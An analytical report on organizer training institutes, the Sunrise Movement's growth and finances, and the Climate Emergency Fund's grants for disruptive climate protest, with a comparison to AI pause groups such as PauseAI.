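The first Beyond Coal staff worked inside an organization that already knew how to campaign. People who start a group from nothing have to learn this elsewhere, and in the US many learned it at a few small training institutes. An institute provides a curriculum, coaches, contact with other alumni and sometimes a tested procedure for starting a group. Hardly any of this appears in the new group's accounts, because the institute and its donors paid for it. Two groups with the same first-year budget may therefore have had very different amounts of help.

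### Green Corps, the Midwest Academy and Power Shift

The Midwest Academy has taught organizing in Chicago since 1973. It runs one standard course for organizers and another for managers, coaches individual staff, and designs training for foundations to offer their grantees. Blue Tent's *Midwest Academy*, a guide for donors, estimates that it has trained 25,000 organizers for many causes, or roughly 500 a year.

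Green Corps trains far fewer people for much longer. The consumer and environmental federation U.S. PIRG launched it in 1992 as a graduate school for environmental organizers, according to Charity Navigator's *Green Corps*. Trainees earn a wage for a year, during which they spend eight weeks in the classroom and work on at least three campaigns. Green Corps reports nearly 450 graduates, or about 13 a year.

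Green Corps spent an average of $1.1 million a year between July 2010 and June 2024, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Green Corps Inc*. At 13 graduates a year, that is about $85,000 per graduate, including wages and a year's work on real campaigns. The organizations running those campaigns probably paid part of it, since fees supplied 63% of Green Corps' income in 2011 and 33% in 2024. Its graduates seem mostly to have strengthened existing groups. Renee Wellman, the current director, graduated from the program and then directed field work for groups including the Wilderness Society and the National Audubon Society.

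The Energy Action Coalition, a student network, held Power Shift conferences in 2007, 2009 and 2011. They gave thousands of students a few days of speeches and workshops on organizing. Students can learn techniques and meet each other in that time, but they have to find coaching elsewhere once they get home.

### Momentum's method

Momentum did more than any other institute to turn training into new groups. Its co-founders include Paul Engler and Carlos Saavedra, a former national coordinator of the immigrant youth network United We Dream. In its first five years it trained more than 1,500 young activists in at least 30 states, according to a VICE profile that the Center for the Working Poor reposted.

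*This Is an Uprising*, a 2016 book by Engler and his brother Mark, sets out the ideas behind it. *The Sunrise Movement's Hybrid Organizing* (Lasoff, 2020) explains their argument. Structure-based organizing builds lasting membership bodies, such as unions, which tend to win limited demands one at a time. Mass protest can draw in huge numbers and change what politicians think possible, but the participants usually don't stay involved. The Englers thought a movement needed both. They also argued that activists can set off a great surge of protest, which they call a "moment of the whirlwind", and can keep many of the people it brings in if they have prepared. In this they disagreed with scholars who attribute such surges to historical events alone.

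A small founding team works in private to settle the group's story (what is wrong and what people can do about it), strategy (how protest will lead to the goal) and structure (who may decide what). It does this before inviting the public because a fast-growing group has no time to argue about these things. Evan Weber, a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement, had taken part in Occupy Wall Street in 2011 and saw it capture attention without a clear direction for what came next. Sunrise's founders wrote eleven principles and a five-year plan with a stage for each year from 2017 to 2021.

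Mass training then spreads the plan beyond the founders. Sunrise taught an orientation course, a second course for organizers and a course for future trainers. Ina Morton, a 20-year-old member in Los Angeles, learned from local members whom national trainers had taught.

Sunrise's local groups, called hubs, don't need permission to act, and any three people may do something in Sunrise's name if they follow its principles. Newcomers also get responsibility early. Morton was asked to plan and lead an action at the Aliso Canyon gas field after about a month. The three-person rule saves a great deal of staff time but doesn't teach people to organize well, so Sunrise also offers new hubs six weeks of training with a coach, during which they build a core team and organize their first local action.

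All this prepares the group for a trigger event, which it may create itself. Momentum teaches a repeating cycle in which members take disruptive action that requires some personal sacrifice, bring in people the action inspired, and train them for something larger. Sunrise occupied Nancy Pelosi's office on a Tuesday in November 2018, and 400 people joined its mass call for newcomers two days later. The next week, 150 actions took place at local congressional offices, and within three weeks the number of hubs had risen from 25 to more than 100.

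The last stage of the plan, a day of mass noncooperation, never happened. Sunrise's organizers told Lasoff in early 2020 that they were building toward the largest such day in history, in December 2020 or January 2021. They hoped for 11 million people, or 3.5% of the US population, a threshold from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to topple dictatorships. That threshold was a doubtful guide to passing laws in a democracy. Sunrise is good evidence that the method can turn sudden attention into local groups, but not that it can produce mass noncooperation.

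### How an incubation runs

Incubation means coaching a founding team through the private stage and the launch. Sunrise's twelve founders all had experience in conventional climate groups or campaigns such as the Sierra Club, 350.org and fossil fuel divestment. Lasoff dates the start to late 2015, while *Inside the Sunrise Movement (it didn’t happen by accident)* (Matthews, Bowlin and Hulac 2018) reports nine months of planning before the launch in April 2017. The founders probably talked for some months before they started planning seriously.

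Neither account gives the cost of those nine months or indicates whether the founders were paid, but one can estimate the value of their time. Sunrise later asked donors for $800 a month to cover one young activist's basic living expenses. At that rate, twelve people for nine months would cost $86,400. At an entry-level salary of $35,000 a year, they would cost $315,000. If the founders worked unpaid or part-time, much of this never appeared in any financial records.

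Weber's previous group, U.S. Climate Plan, never became widely known. He helped set it up in January 2014 to promote a policy paper, and waited tables and delivered food by bicycle while he tried to get it going. By 2017 he had Momentum's method, but he also had eleven co-founders, and Donald Trump was president, so the training alone can't explain why his next group became better known.

Saavedra also runs the Ayni Institute in Massachusetts, which combines training with fiscal sponsorship. It grew out of Movement Mastery, a training group he formed in 2012, according to InfluenceWatch's *Ayni Institute*. Ayni was the fiscal sponsor of Movimiento Cosecha, a decentralized movement for immigrant rights. In 2020 Ayni spent $970,700, or 93% of its total spending, on the program line that included Cosecha, according to Impala's *Ayni Institute Inc*. Its total spending that year is therefore a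 poor measure of what it spent on training. By 2024 Ayni's return named a different sponsored project, a neighborhood group in East Boston.

Momentum also helped start IfNotNow, a movement of young American Jews opposed to Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, and Dissenters, a campus antiwar group. Neither grew nearly as large as Sunrise. Sunrise may well be the exception, but nobody outside the institutes can calculate a success rate, because teams that took the training and gave up before launching leave almost no public record.

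Saavedra and Paul Engler are now trying to repeat the process. Climate Emergency Fund's *Climate Resistance Incubator* describes a project they lead with Saul Levin, political director of the Green New Deal Network. They plan to train and coach core teams for long campaigns and prepare them for repression. The fund wants to raise money for both the trainers and the new groups, so founders would not have to find seed funding separately.

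### What the institutes spend

All four institutes are 501(c)(3) charities. Their tax returns appear in ProPublica's *Momentum Community* and *Midwest Academy Inc*, Siviq's *Ayni Institute Inc*, and the Green Corps record. Cause IQ gives the number of employees at Green Corps, and Intellispect gives the number at the Midwest Academy.

| | Spending, 2019 | Spending, 2024 | Fees as share of 2024 income | Employees |
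|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Corps (years ending in June) | $664,000 | $973,000 | 33% | 19 (2023) |
| Midwest Academy | $657,000 | $1,968,000 | 29% | 10 (2023) |
| Momentum | $577,000 | $1,625,000 | 3% | not given |
| Ayni | $469,000 | $958,000 | 9% | 7 (2024) |

Together the institutes spent $5.5 million in 2024, less than a fifth of the $30 million a year that Beyond Coal once had. Only Green Corps works mainly on the environment. Momentum paid about $582,000 in salaries in 2024, including roughly $82,000 to each of its two directors. If its other staff earned around $60,000 each, it had the equivalent of about nine full-time staff.

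Momentum's income more than doubled from $637,000 in 2019 to $1.5 million in 2020, soon after Sunrise became famous. Donors were probably becoming more willing to pay for organizer training in general, rather than rewarding Sunrise's success, because gifts to the Midwest Academy also rose, from $109,000 in 2019 to $2.1 million in 2024, though it had launched nothing comparable. The Packard Foundation, one of the sponsors of the 2007 climate plan, made modest gifts to Momentum starting in 2022. Its *Momentum Community Inc* lists $100,000 that year and $50,000 in 2024, which was 7% and 4% of Momentum's income in those years.

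Momentum received the larger sums after its best-known work. In 2018, the year of the Pelosi sit-in, it spent less than $400,000 in total, or about $500,000 in 2024 dollars.

### Does training last?

Hahrie Han's research on local chapters gives the best reason to expect that training organizers increases participation. The successful chapters she studied coached their members over long periods and gave them real responsibility. This is close to what Green Corps does and what Sunrise asks of its hubs, but much less like a weekend course. Han's comparison can't rule out that the successful chapters had unusually able leaders who chose to coach members but would have attracted many people anyway.

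The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. According to the summary of his findings in da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, applicants who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their organizing experience, and less in the strength of their convictions. This suggests that the network a trainee joins could matter as much as the lessons. But the applicants had chosen to gain their experience, so a course might not have the same effect on an ordinary supporter who is sent on one.

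Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in the 1970s that building organizations can harm a movement by drawing energy away from the disruption that wins concessions. Aldon Morris replied that the civil rights sit-ins had depended on organizations, including Black churches and colleges. Lasoff's account of Sunrise supports Morris, but it rests largely on interviews with five of Sunrise's own organizers, conducted while enthusiasm was high. Bill Moyer, a movement strategist, warned more narrowly that people who train activists for mass protest often lack the skills to keep a movement going afterward.

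### Training for AI activists

PauseCon, PauseAI's conference series, is the nearest equivalent in AI activism. At the first, in 2025, dozens of volunteers learned about advocacy, organizing and the technical side of AI governance, handed out flyers and held a protest. The second, in Brussels in February 2026, drew about 80 people from 15 countries. Within weeks, according to da Rui and Fournes, alumni had founded PauseAI Belgium and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. Both writers work for PauseAI and were appealing for donations, but a new national group is a concrete result.

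Momentum trained about 300 people a year in its first five years, so one PauseCon of this size reaches a bit over a quarter as many. PauseAI hopes to hold two a year. It has run its entire organization on an average of under $200,000 a year, about half of what Momentum spent in 2018.

PauseAI also trains people between conferences. In Germany, a volunteer who works full-time on local groups plans the first event with a new leader, travels to the city to help with flyers, and then adds the group to a monthly call. The national chapter tries to make sure the group could continue if its leader left. This is organizing in Han's sense, and it costs little more than train fares because the volunteer is unpaid.

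Da Rui and Fournes, citing the Englers, expect a trigger event to open a brief opportunity for a pause. PauseAI has built a rapid-response system for such moments and used it once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. Volunteers said the broadcast helped them understand the news and explain it to others. Sunrise's mass call, by contrast, was meant to recruit strangers, and PauseAI has yet to show that it can do that quickly. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer, already more than the organization can take in.

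PauseAI reversed the order Momentum teaches. It began in 2023 as an online chat server, and for a time a shifting group of around twenty people set its direction. It adopted a charter for its chapters only after its leadership changed in December 2025. The charter gives the center more control than Sunrise's rule of three does, since PauseAI can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name and handles important press requests centrally.

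If any three members could speak for PauseAI, its message might soon change. In a reply to da Rui and Fournes, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

Former climate activists have brought their experience into AI groups mainly by joining or founding them, as Felix De Simone did at PauseAI US and several founders did at Irreplaceable. Social Change Lab's founder worked with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, but the lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* doesn't offer coaching; it proposes experiments on which messages would move people to act.

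AI pause groups seem to have no dedicated incubator. Donors could buy some of the help an incubator would provide from the Midwest Academy, which already trains grantees for foundations. The academy might be an awkward fit, though, because its purpose is to advance social, economic and racial justice and PauseAI is trying hard to stay nonpartisan.

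## The Sunrise Movement: from a small grant to a large paid staff

One of Sunrise's founders, Evan Weber, already ran a charity, so they did not have to create one. In the summer of 2013 Weber, his Wesleyan University friend Matthew Lichtash and a visiting professor, Michael Dorsey, won a $30,000 grant to write a national climate plan. The Sierra Club let them work from its Washington office, according to Matthews and colleagues. After two months they had a plan of about 35 pages that relied heavily on carbon taxes. The charity they set up to promote the plan, U.S. Climate Plan, later became the Sunrise Movement Education Fund.

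The charity's income was $65,505 in 2015 and $119,331 in 2016, according to ProPublica's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*. Weber was the only paid officer, earning a little under $20,000 a year. The charity spent $90,065 in 2016, so it can't have paid the twelve founders close to full wages while they planned the new movement.

The first donors to Sunrise itself were mostly organizations that already paid for climate activism. 350.org gave some early money, and the Sierra Club Foundation gave $50,000. Inside Philanthropy's *Sunrise Movement is Shaking Up the Climate Debate* (2019) names the Wallace Global Fund, the Winslow Foundation and the Rockefeller Family Fund as early foundation supporters. Wallace had also backed the divestment campaigns, and the Rockefeller Family Fund had been 1Sky's fiscal sponsor.

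Sunrise first appeared in public in April 2017 at a climate protest in Washington, where the team canvassed the crowd for supporters. In June it presented its strategy to 30 young climate leaders at a training in Philadelphia. Over the next year it held 31 more trainings for 537 people and set up chapters in 15 states, according to its own account in Benevity's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*. The charity spent $38,157 on wages in 2017, enough for about one entry-level employee.

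### Two entities, one staff

In 2017 the founders added a political arm, a 501(c)(4) called Sunrise Movement. It took in $77,791 that year and spent $31,210, according to ProPublica's *Sunrise Movement*. The charity trains organizers and educates the public, while the political arm works on elections and endorsed Bernie Sanders for president in January 2020.

Sunrise's charity and political arm share staff. The charity employs them, and the political arm reimburses it for the time they spend on political work, according to the political arm's 2022 return in Civic Intelligence's Siviq tax database. The return lists no employees, although the political arm spent $1.5 million on pay and benefits. Anyone relying on the employee count alone would wrongly conclude that Sunrise ran on volunteers.

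The original returns for 2018 seem to have counted some of this shared spending twice. The charity first reported spending $642,800 that year. After an audit, it filed an amended return that cut the figure to $360,594 and removed $273,319 in program revenue (reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*). That revenue was probably mostly the political arm's payments for shared staff. On the amended figures, the charity and the political arm together spent about $773,000 in 2018 (roughly $970,000 in 2024 dollars), compared with nearly $1.1 million on the original returns.

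The table gives both entities' accounts in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The 2024 figures for the political arm come from Grantable's *Sunrise Movement*.

| Year | Charity income | Charity spending | Political arm income | Political arm spending | People employed during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 | not given |
| 2018 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 22 |
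| 2019 | 4.26 | 1.90 | 3.81 | 2.32 | 98 |
| 2020 (first return) | 11.68 | 6.74 | 7.02 | 1.99 | 157 |
| 2021 | 14.68 | 8.40 | 4.13 | 3.96 | not given |
| 2022 | 5.10 | 8.95 | 3.23 | 3.58 | not given |
| 2023 | 4.98 | 7.00 | 2.46 | 2.51 | 71 |
| 2024 | 3.68 | 4.66 | 2.63 | 1.58 | 61 |

The charity's assets grew just as fast, from $90,759 at the end of 2017 to $280,633 in 2018, $2.7 million in 2019 and $8.3 million in 2020. The 2019 total included $1.0 million in pledges that donors had not yet paid, equal to about a quarter of the charity's income that year, according to Civic Intelligence.

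The employee counts make the staff look larger than it was. The two entities paid about $1.2 million in wages in 2019, or $12,300 for each of the 98 people, so many must have worked part-time or for only a few months. At a salary of $35,000, the same money would have paid about 35 people for the full year, roughly double the 16 full-time staff Sunrise had in December 2018.

The accounts for 2020 are less reliable. The charity's first return for that year, which Civic Intelligence dates to October 2021, shows income of $11.7 million and spending of $6.7 million. It also shows payroll taxes of $1.3 million on wages of $3.4 million, a rate of nearly 40%, although employers normally pay about 8%. A second return, which Civic Intelligence dates to November 2023, shows income of $19.3 million and spending of $4.4 million.

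The two returns probably assign some of the same gifts to different years. The charity's balance at the end of 2021 fits the first return but not the second, so adding the second return's $19.3 million to the $14.7 million reported for 2021 would count several million dollars twice. Based on its balances, the charity seems to have taken in $24 million to $27 million over 2020 and 2021 combined, whichever return is right.

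### The sit-in and the money

Sunrise's growth in late 2018 is one of the better tests of whether a movement's money comes before or after its growth, because Sunrise staff disclosed the group's size and finances twice within about two months of the sit-in. The last two rows show the first large foundation grants that can be dated.

| Date | People and activity | Money |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | First national training, for 30 leaders | Both entities take in $286,000 during 2017 |
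| Mid-2018 | 537 more people trained, chapters in 15 states | Foundations provide most of the budget |
| Fall 2018 | 25 hubs; about 85 people work on elections in five states | Spending for the year is about three times that of 2017 |
| 13 November 2018 | Sit-in at Pelosi's office, 51 arrests | Donations surge |
| December 2018 | More than 100 hubs, 16 full-time staff; over 1,000 activists visit nearly 50 congressional offices | About $1 million raised since the launch |
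| Early January 2019 | Hubs in 33 states, still 16 staff | 1,140 new monthly donors; talks with new foundations |
| September 2019 | Staff growing through the year | $500,000 from the Bullitt Foundation |
| 2020 | 157 people employed during the year | $1.1 million from the Packard Foundation |

In the six weeks after the sit-in, Sunrise gained 90 hubs, bringing the total to roughly 115, without adding any staff. William Lawrence, a co-founder who ran its fundraising, told Inside Philanthropy in January 2019 that Sunrise was only starting to talk to new foundations. The larger climate funders were not yet supporting it. Sunrise therefore added these hubs at least several months before it received the large grants.

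Seed funding from foundations helped pay for the network that was ready to take in newcomers in November 2018. Foundations provided about 55% of that year's budget, individuals 35%, and nonprofit partners the rest. The original tax returns show gifts of $981,199 to the two entities that year, which matches Lawrence's "just under $1 million", so foundations gave about $540,000. Sunrise had also tried out its tactics before November. In August, more than 30 activists held a seven-hour sit-in at the office of California's governor, and others protested at the New York governor's office, but neither protest made the group famous.

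Luck and timing also mattered. Sunrise chose the week after the midterm elections because it expected no other group to be ready. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won a House seat in New York with Sunrise's support, joined the protesters. Weber credited "star power and firepower that took it through the roof". An AI pause group with the same budget and training might therefore see much less growth from its best action.

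Most of the rise in income that followed must have come from sources other than small donors, including many large gifts. The two entities took in $8.1 million in 2019, more than three times their $2.5 million target. If the 1,140 new monthly donors gave $20 a month each, they added about $274,000 a year, which was helpful for a group that had spent $773,000 in 2018 but only a small part of the 2019 total.

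The Bullitt Foundation's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund-2019b* records a $500,000 grant to mobilize young people for the 50th anniversary of Earth Day in April 2020. The grant began ten months after the sit-in and was almost as large as the charity's total income in 2018. By the anniversary, the pandemic had made large gatherings impossible.

Sunrise then grew as its funding increased, so it is harder to tell which caused the other. The new money clearly paid for staff and training, but it is much less clear that it led to another surge of new hubs like the one in November 2018. The pandemic would have made such a surge difficult whatever the budget.

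### Who paid for the expansion

InfluenceWatch's *Sunrise Movement*, a critical profile, lists these 2019 grants to Sunrise's political arm: $200,000 from the Grove Action Fund, $175,000 from Tides Advocacy, $150,000 from the Fund for a Better Future and $75,000 from Economic Security Project Action. With a smaller grant from the Tides Foundation, they total $628,750, about 16% of the political arm's income that year. Several of these donors are intermediaries, so the original source of the money is often unknown.

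The foundations behind the 2007 climate plan were late to fund Sunrise. The Packard Foundation's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund* lists two general support grants in 2020, of $850,000 and $250,000, which the group could spend as it chose. Together they made up about 9% of the charity's 2020 income on the first return, or 6% on the second.

Hewlett was more cautious. In August 2020 it gave the charity $71,500 for financial planning and organizational capacity, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund*, and in November 2023 it gave $200,000 for general support. InfluenceWatch's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund* cites the foundation's 2019 tax return, so Hewlett may have started giving earlier. Hewlett's 2008 commitment to ClimateWorks was 2,500 times as large as its 2023 grant to Sunrise.

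The charity's returns show how much it depends on large donors, though they don't name them. Each return reports how much large private donors gave over the past five years, counting only the part of each donor's giving that exceeded 2% of the charity's total support. That amount was 23% of all gifts in 2014–18, 29% in 2016–20 and 46% in 2020–24, according to the amended 2018 return, the first 2020 return and the 2024 return. The last figure may be somewhat off because of the confusion over 2020, and all three leave out gifts from other public charities. The figures still suggest that Sunrise came to depend more on large donors after the sit-in made it famous.

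The political arm's funding is also fairly concentrated. Its largest grant in 2024 was more than $400,000, or at least 15% of its income, according to Impala's *Sunrise Movement*, though no single funder provided half of that income.

### Pay, conflict and a shrinking payroll

In its first years, Sunrise paid people according to what they said they needed. Varshini Prakash, the executive director, earned $24,000 in 2018, and the charity's return lists her as working 40 hours a week across the two entities. The charity spent $41,049 on meals that year and $7,261 on rent, which is plausible for a group that mostly ran trainings and borrowed space or rented it cheaply. It attributed $361 to fundraising.

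By 2023 Sunrise was paying more ordinary professional salaries. The chief financial officer earned about $139,000 from the two entities, and the managing director earned $108,000 from the charity. A payroll of this size needed managers, and Hewlett's planning grant suggests that at least one funder thought Sunrise's finances had not kept up with its growth. Sunrise also had to refile two years' returns, which supports that view. Low pay had made the early budget go further, but it is hard to recruit experienced managers for $24,000 a year, or to keep organizers at that salary once they have families.

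Sunrise also had internal disputes over money. In June 2021 Alex O'Keefe, the former creative director, said Sunrise had fired him for accusing colleagues of ignoring Black members and being beholden to self-interested donors. Prakash replied that O'Keefe hadn't shown up to work in months. InfluenceWatch reports both versions. A movement group that grows quickly on foundation money invites charges like O'Keefe's, whether or not his was fair. Packard's last listed grant, $45,000 in 2021, paid for someone to facilitate "transformative conversations at Sunrise", which suggests that the disagreements went beyond one employee.

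The loose structure that had let hubs multiply so quickly also caused trouble, because any hub could act in the movement's name and the national staff had to answer for it. In October 2021 the Washington, DC hub pulled out of a voting rights rally because several Jewish groups it called Zionist were taking part. InfluenceWatch attributes the decision to Sunrise as a whole, as many people did at the time.

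Sunrise's money declined more slowly than the attention it received. The charity's income fell by about two-thirds in 2022, from $14.7 million to $5.1 million, while its spending rose slightly, to $8.9 million. It covered the gap with savings from better-funded years. Its spending on pay and benefits then fell from $6.6 million in 2022 to $4.4 million in 2023 and $3.0 million in 2024, and the number of people it employed fell from 157 in 2020 to 61 in 2024. These totals don't separate layoffs from departures that Sunrise chose not to replace, but a 54% cut in pay and benefits over two years would be hard to achieve without layoffs.

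The pandemic moved much of Sunrise's work online, beginning with the Sunrise School, a set of web courses it launched in March 2020. Joe Biden's election gave Sunrise access to officials, but the movement was built to pressure Democratic leaders, which became harder once those leaders were passing climate laws. In June 2021, Sunrise blockaded the White House gates to demand more than Biden's infrastructure compromise offered, and police arrested dozens of people. The blockade didn't set off growth like that of 2018.

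Sunrise kept funding organizing as it shrank. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 describes week-long summer camps that taught hundreds of high school students to organize, and a fellowship in Miami whose members canvassed every week in Black and Latino neighborhoods. In 2024 the charity gave $496,460 in stipends to 121 volunteers, about $4,100 each. Lawrence had argued in 2019 that successful movements depend on the unpaid work of tens of thousands of people. The stipends are a modest and inexpensive departure from that model, costing about as much in total as eight staff members paid $60,000 each.

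The volunteer estimates in the returns don't reliably show whether participation fell, because the charity almost certainly changed what it was counting, perhaps from active members to anyone who had signed up for something. It reported 2,000 volunteers in both 2019 and 2020, then 43,590 in 2023 and 39,710 in 2024.

### Was it a good use of climate donations?

Charity evaluators disagreed about Sunrise when it was near its financial peak. Giving Green, which advises climate donors, recommended both Sunrise and the Clean Air Task Force, an insider advocacy group that works on clean energy policy and technology, in 2020. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended the task force but not Sunrise. Critics in the effective altruism movement argued that the evidence for Sunrise was much weaker than for the task force and that Sunrise's partisan campaigning might make climate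 policy harder to pass with Republican votes. Giving Green later dropped its recommendation of Sunrise.

The case for Sunrise is that it quickly changed the Democratic agenda. Fewer than 20 members of the incoming Congress supported a Green New Deal at the start of December 2018, and more than 45 did five weeks later. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced a resolution in February 2019, it had 67 co-sponsors. Lasoff adds that within a year or so, eleven of the remaining twelve Democratic presidential candidates supported it. Few groups spending under $1 million a year have had a similar effect, even if Ocasio-Cortez deserves a good share of the credit.

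The critics' worry about partisanship also had some basis. Carlos Curbelo, then perhaps the most prominent Republican in Congress who supported climate action, called Sunrise's tactics "truly deplorable" after the sit-in. In September 2020 Sunrise joined about 100 groups in opposing a House clean energy bill that they thought did too little to restrict fossil fuels. But the 2010 defeat had already shown how few Republican votes the bipartisan approach could win. The large climate spending law of 2022 passed with only Democratic votes, which is roughly what Sunrise had been counting on. Many other groups also worked for that law, and nobody has a good estimate of how much Sunrise contributed.

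Both sides paid too little attention to timing. The best evidence for Sunrise concerns what it did in 2018, on about $773,000. By late 2020, a donor who followed the recommendation was giving to a group whose two entities took in at least $18.7 million that year. The charity ended 2020 with enough reserves to cover 14 months of spending at that year's rate, according to its first return, or four years, according to its second, so an extra gift was likely to go unspent for a while.

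A donor could not have learned this from the tax returns, because the charity didn't sign its 2019 return until February 2021. The latest return available in late 2020 showed income of $591,764. Evaluators may well have asked Sunrise for newer figures, but anyone relying on public records would have seen a small group in need of money for about two years after that was no longer true.

### The latest accounts

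In 2024 Sunrise's charity and political arm together spent $6.2 million, half of what they had spent in 2022 but still about 20% more than in 2019 after inflation. Their combined income was $6.3 million, so together they roughly broke even. The charity ran a deficit of about $977,000, while the political arm took in $1.0 million more than it spent. The political arm seems to have used much of this surplus to repay what it owed the charity for shared staff.

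The charity ended 2024 with $9.7 million in net assets, nearly all in cash and savings, according to Civic Intelligence. That would last about two years at its 2024 rate of spending, compared with roughly five months for 350.org. In September 2025 Sunrise's hubs voted to broaden their focus to include opposing President Trump, and in October 2026 Sunrise was a partner in the AI walkout. It entered this period with a much smaller staff than in 2020, but it held more than 12 times what its two entities had spent in the year of the Pelosi sit-in.

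## The Climate Emergency Fund and money for disruptive protest

Police sometimes arrested Sunrise's members, but most of its work was training and public education, which foundations could support without much worry. Extinction Rebellion was harder for them to fund. It began in Britain in 2018, demanded zero carbon emissions by 2025, and blocked roads and bridges with volunteers who expected to go to jail. Disruptive protest of this kind is nonviolent but interrupts normal business, often at the risk of arrest. US foundations had long favored environmental groups that avoided protest of any kind, as Jenkins and colleagues found, and lawbreaking gave their trustees another reason not to fund the group.

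The new groups were also bad at asking for money. Climate Emergency Fund's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes activists as inexperienced fundraisers and philanthropy as poorly equipped to support protest. The groups needed only small sums. A protest group must rent rooms, print leaflets and train people, but its largest cost is usually the living expenses of a few organizers who would otherwise need another job.

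### Founders and first grants

After the Woolsey Fire in California in late 2018, the filmmaker Rory Kennedy and the investor Trevor Neilson began discussing how to make people take climate change more seriously. They took their idea to Aileen Getty, an heiress to the Getty oil fortune. The three launched the Climate Emergency Fund in July 2019 with Sarah Ezzy, who managed Getty's foundation. The fund is a 501(c)(3) charity that raises money and passes it on to protest groups.

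The Climate Emergency Fund opened with $600,000 in pledges, including $500,000 from Getty, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Aileen Getty and Rory Kennedy Lead New Climate Fund to Support Activists* (2019). Stanford Social Innovation Review later credited Getty with the whole $600,000, but the Chronicle's report from the time is more likely to be right. Getty told The Energy 202, a Washington Post newsletter, that even if the approach failed, it was better than continuing with methods that had changed nothing (*Cash, banners and bullhorns*, 2019).

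The first three grants went to Extinction Rebellion's New York and Los Angeles chapters and to a group called the Climate Mobilization. Within months the fund had made 26 grants worth about $800,000, as Giving Compass reported, or roughly one a week. Many were small. InfluenceWatch's *Climate Emergency Fund*, a critical profile that cites the 2019 tax return, lists grants from $7,500 to $75,000, including $10,000 for an Extinction Rebellion group in southwest Michigan. In the launch statement (Climate Emergency Fund (2019)), Neilson had spoken of hundreds or even thousands of new activist groups, far more than this money could start.

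Extinction Rebellion had grown before the fund existed. By the time Getty's money arrived, the group's protests had helped push the British Parliament to declare a climate emergency, and Ezzy told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this success was part of the attraction.

### What a charity may pay for when people expect arrest

US tax law is the main limit on funding disruptive protest. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service ruled that an antiwar group could not be tax-exempt under either section 501(c)(3) or section 501(c)(4), because its main activity was sponsoring demonstrations at which it urged people to break local ordinances. A charity that paid directly for illegal blockades would risk its own tax-exempt status.

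The fund deals with this by paying only for the legal parts of a campaign. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Case Statement* (2026) lists these as public education, recruitment, training, promotion, organizers' wages and other running costs. Every grantee signs an agreement not to spend the money on anything that could be unlawful, according to the fund's 2024 tax return. If a group plans to block a road, the fund can pay the organizer who recruits the volunteers and the rent for their training hall, but the group would have to find the money for chains or glue elsewhere.

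This distinction matters a great deal legally, but it limits a protest group very little in practice. Chains and glue are cheap, and a grant that covers wages lets the group spend other donations on everything else.

The fund tells donors that they are "fully insulated from legal risk" and accepts anonymous gifts. Groups that take part in protests have no such protection. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay a pipeline company more than $660 million over protests in 2016 and 2017, though a judge later roughly halved the sum.

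### Applying for a grant

Applicants to the Climate Emergency Fund need legal nonprofit status or a fiscal sponsor that has it. Since early 2022, they have also had to use disruptive tactics or directly support groups that do. Grantable's *Climate Emergency Fund Grant* lists typical grants as $25,000 to $85,000, while the Stanford Social Innovation Review gives a range of $50,000 to $100,000. In 2025 the fund made 47 grants to 40 organizations, averaging about $87,000 each.

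Reviewers look for experienced leaders, a worked-out strategy and a way to absorb new volunteers quickly. They approve a budget before the fund pays out any money. At the end of the grant, the group accounts for each item in that budget and reports how many people it trained, how many attended and how much press coverage it got. The fund then grades its grantees. In 2021, 40% earned a B- or better, compared with 80% in each of the next two years.

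Groups can apply at any time (Grantable's *Climate Emergency Fund Grants*). The fund doesn't publish how long decisions take, but its pace in 2019 suggests weeks, whereas a large foundation often takes months.

More than half of the grant money goes to wages. The Climate Emergency Fund says an early grant usually lets an all-volunteer group support two or three full-time organizers. If an $87,000 grant went entirely to wages and was split evenly among three people, each would get $29,000. Many grantees pay staff only enough to live on, as Sunrise did in its first years.

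### Income, grants and staff

The figures below are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Figures through 2024 are for the 501(c)(3). The 2025 figures are consolidated and may include a related entity, but in 2024 the consolidated accounts differed from the 501(c)(3)'s by only about 1% on income and spending. The 2019 and 2020 figures come from InfluenceWatch, except the 2019 grants figure, which comes from Giving Compass. Figures for 2021 through 2024 come from the tax returns for 2022 (which also covers 2021), 2023 and 2024. The 2025 figures come from the unaudited accounts in Climate Emergency Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

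| Year | Income | Grants | Total spending | People employed during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.38 | about 0.8 | 0.84 | not given |
| 2020 | 1.45 | not given | 2.21 | not given |
| 2021 | 2.30 | 1.34 | 1.82 | not given |
| 2022 | 6.05 | 5.00 | 6.06 | 5 |
| 2023 | 4.80 | 3.60 | 4.68 | 7 |
| 2024 | 5.64 | 4.32 | 5.37 | 8 |
| 2025 | 4.68 | 4.10 | 5.18 | 4 on the staff list in early 2026 |

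The fund says it has given $22.5 million to 156 organizations since 2019. Based on the table, its grants through 2025 total at most $21.4 million, even if all spending in 2019 and 2020 is counted as grants, so the fund's figure may include some grants from early 2026.

The fund's income more than doubled in 2022. That September the film director Adam McKay joined the board and pledged $4 million. The pledge equaled about two-thirds of the year's donations, though he may have paid it over several years. The heiress Abigail Disney gave $200,000.

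The fund now counts 5,800 donors, but a few give far more than the rest. Large private donors supplied at least 31% of its gifts from 2020 to 2024, counting only what each gave above about $408,000. The share for Sunrise's charity was 46% by the same measure. The fund's true share could be much higher, because the calculation leaves out gifts wealthy people make through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at other charities.

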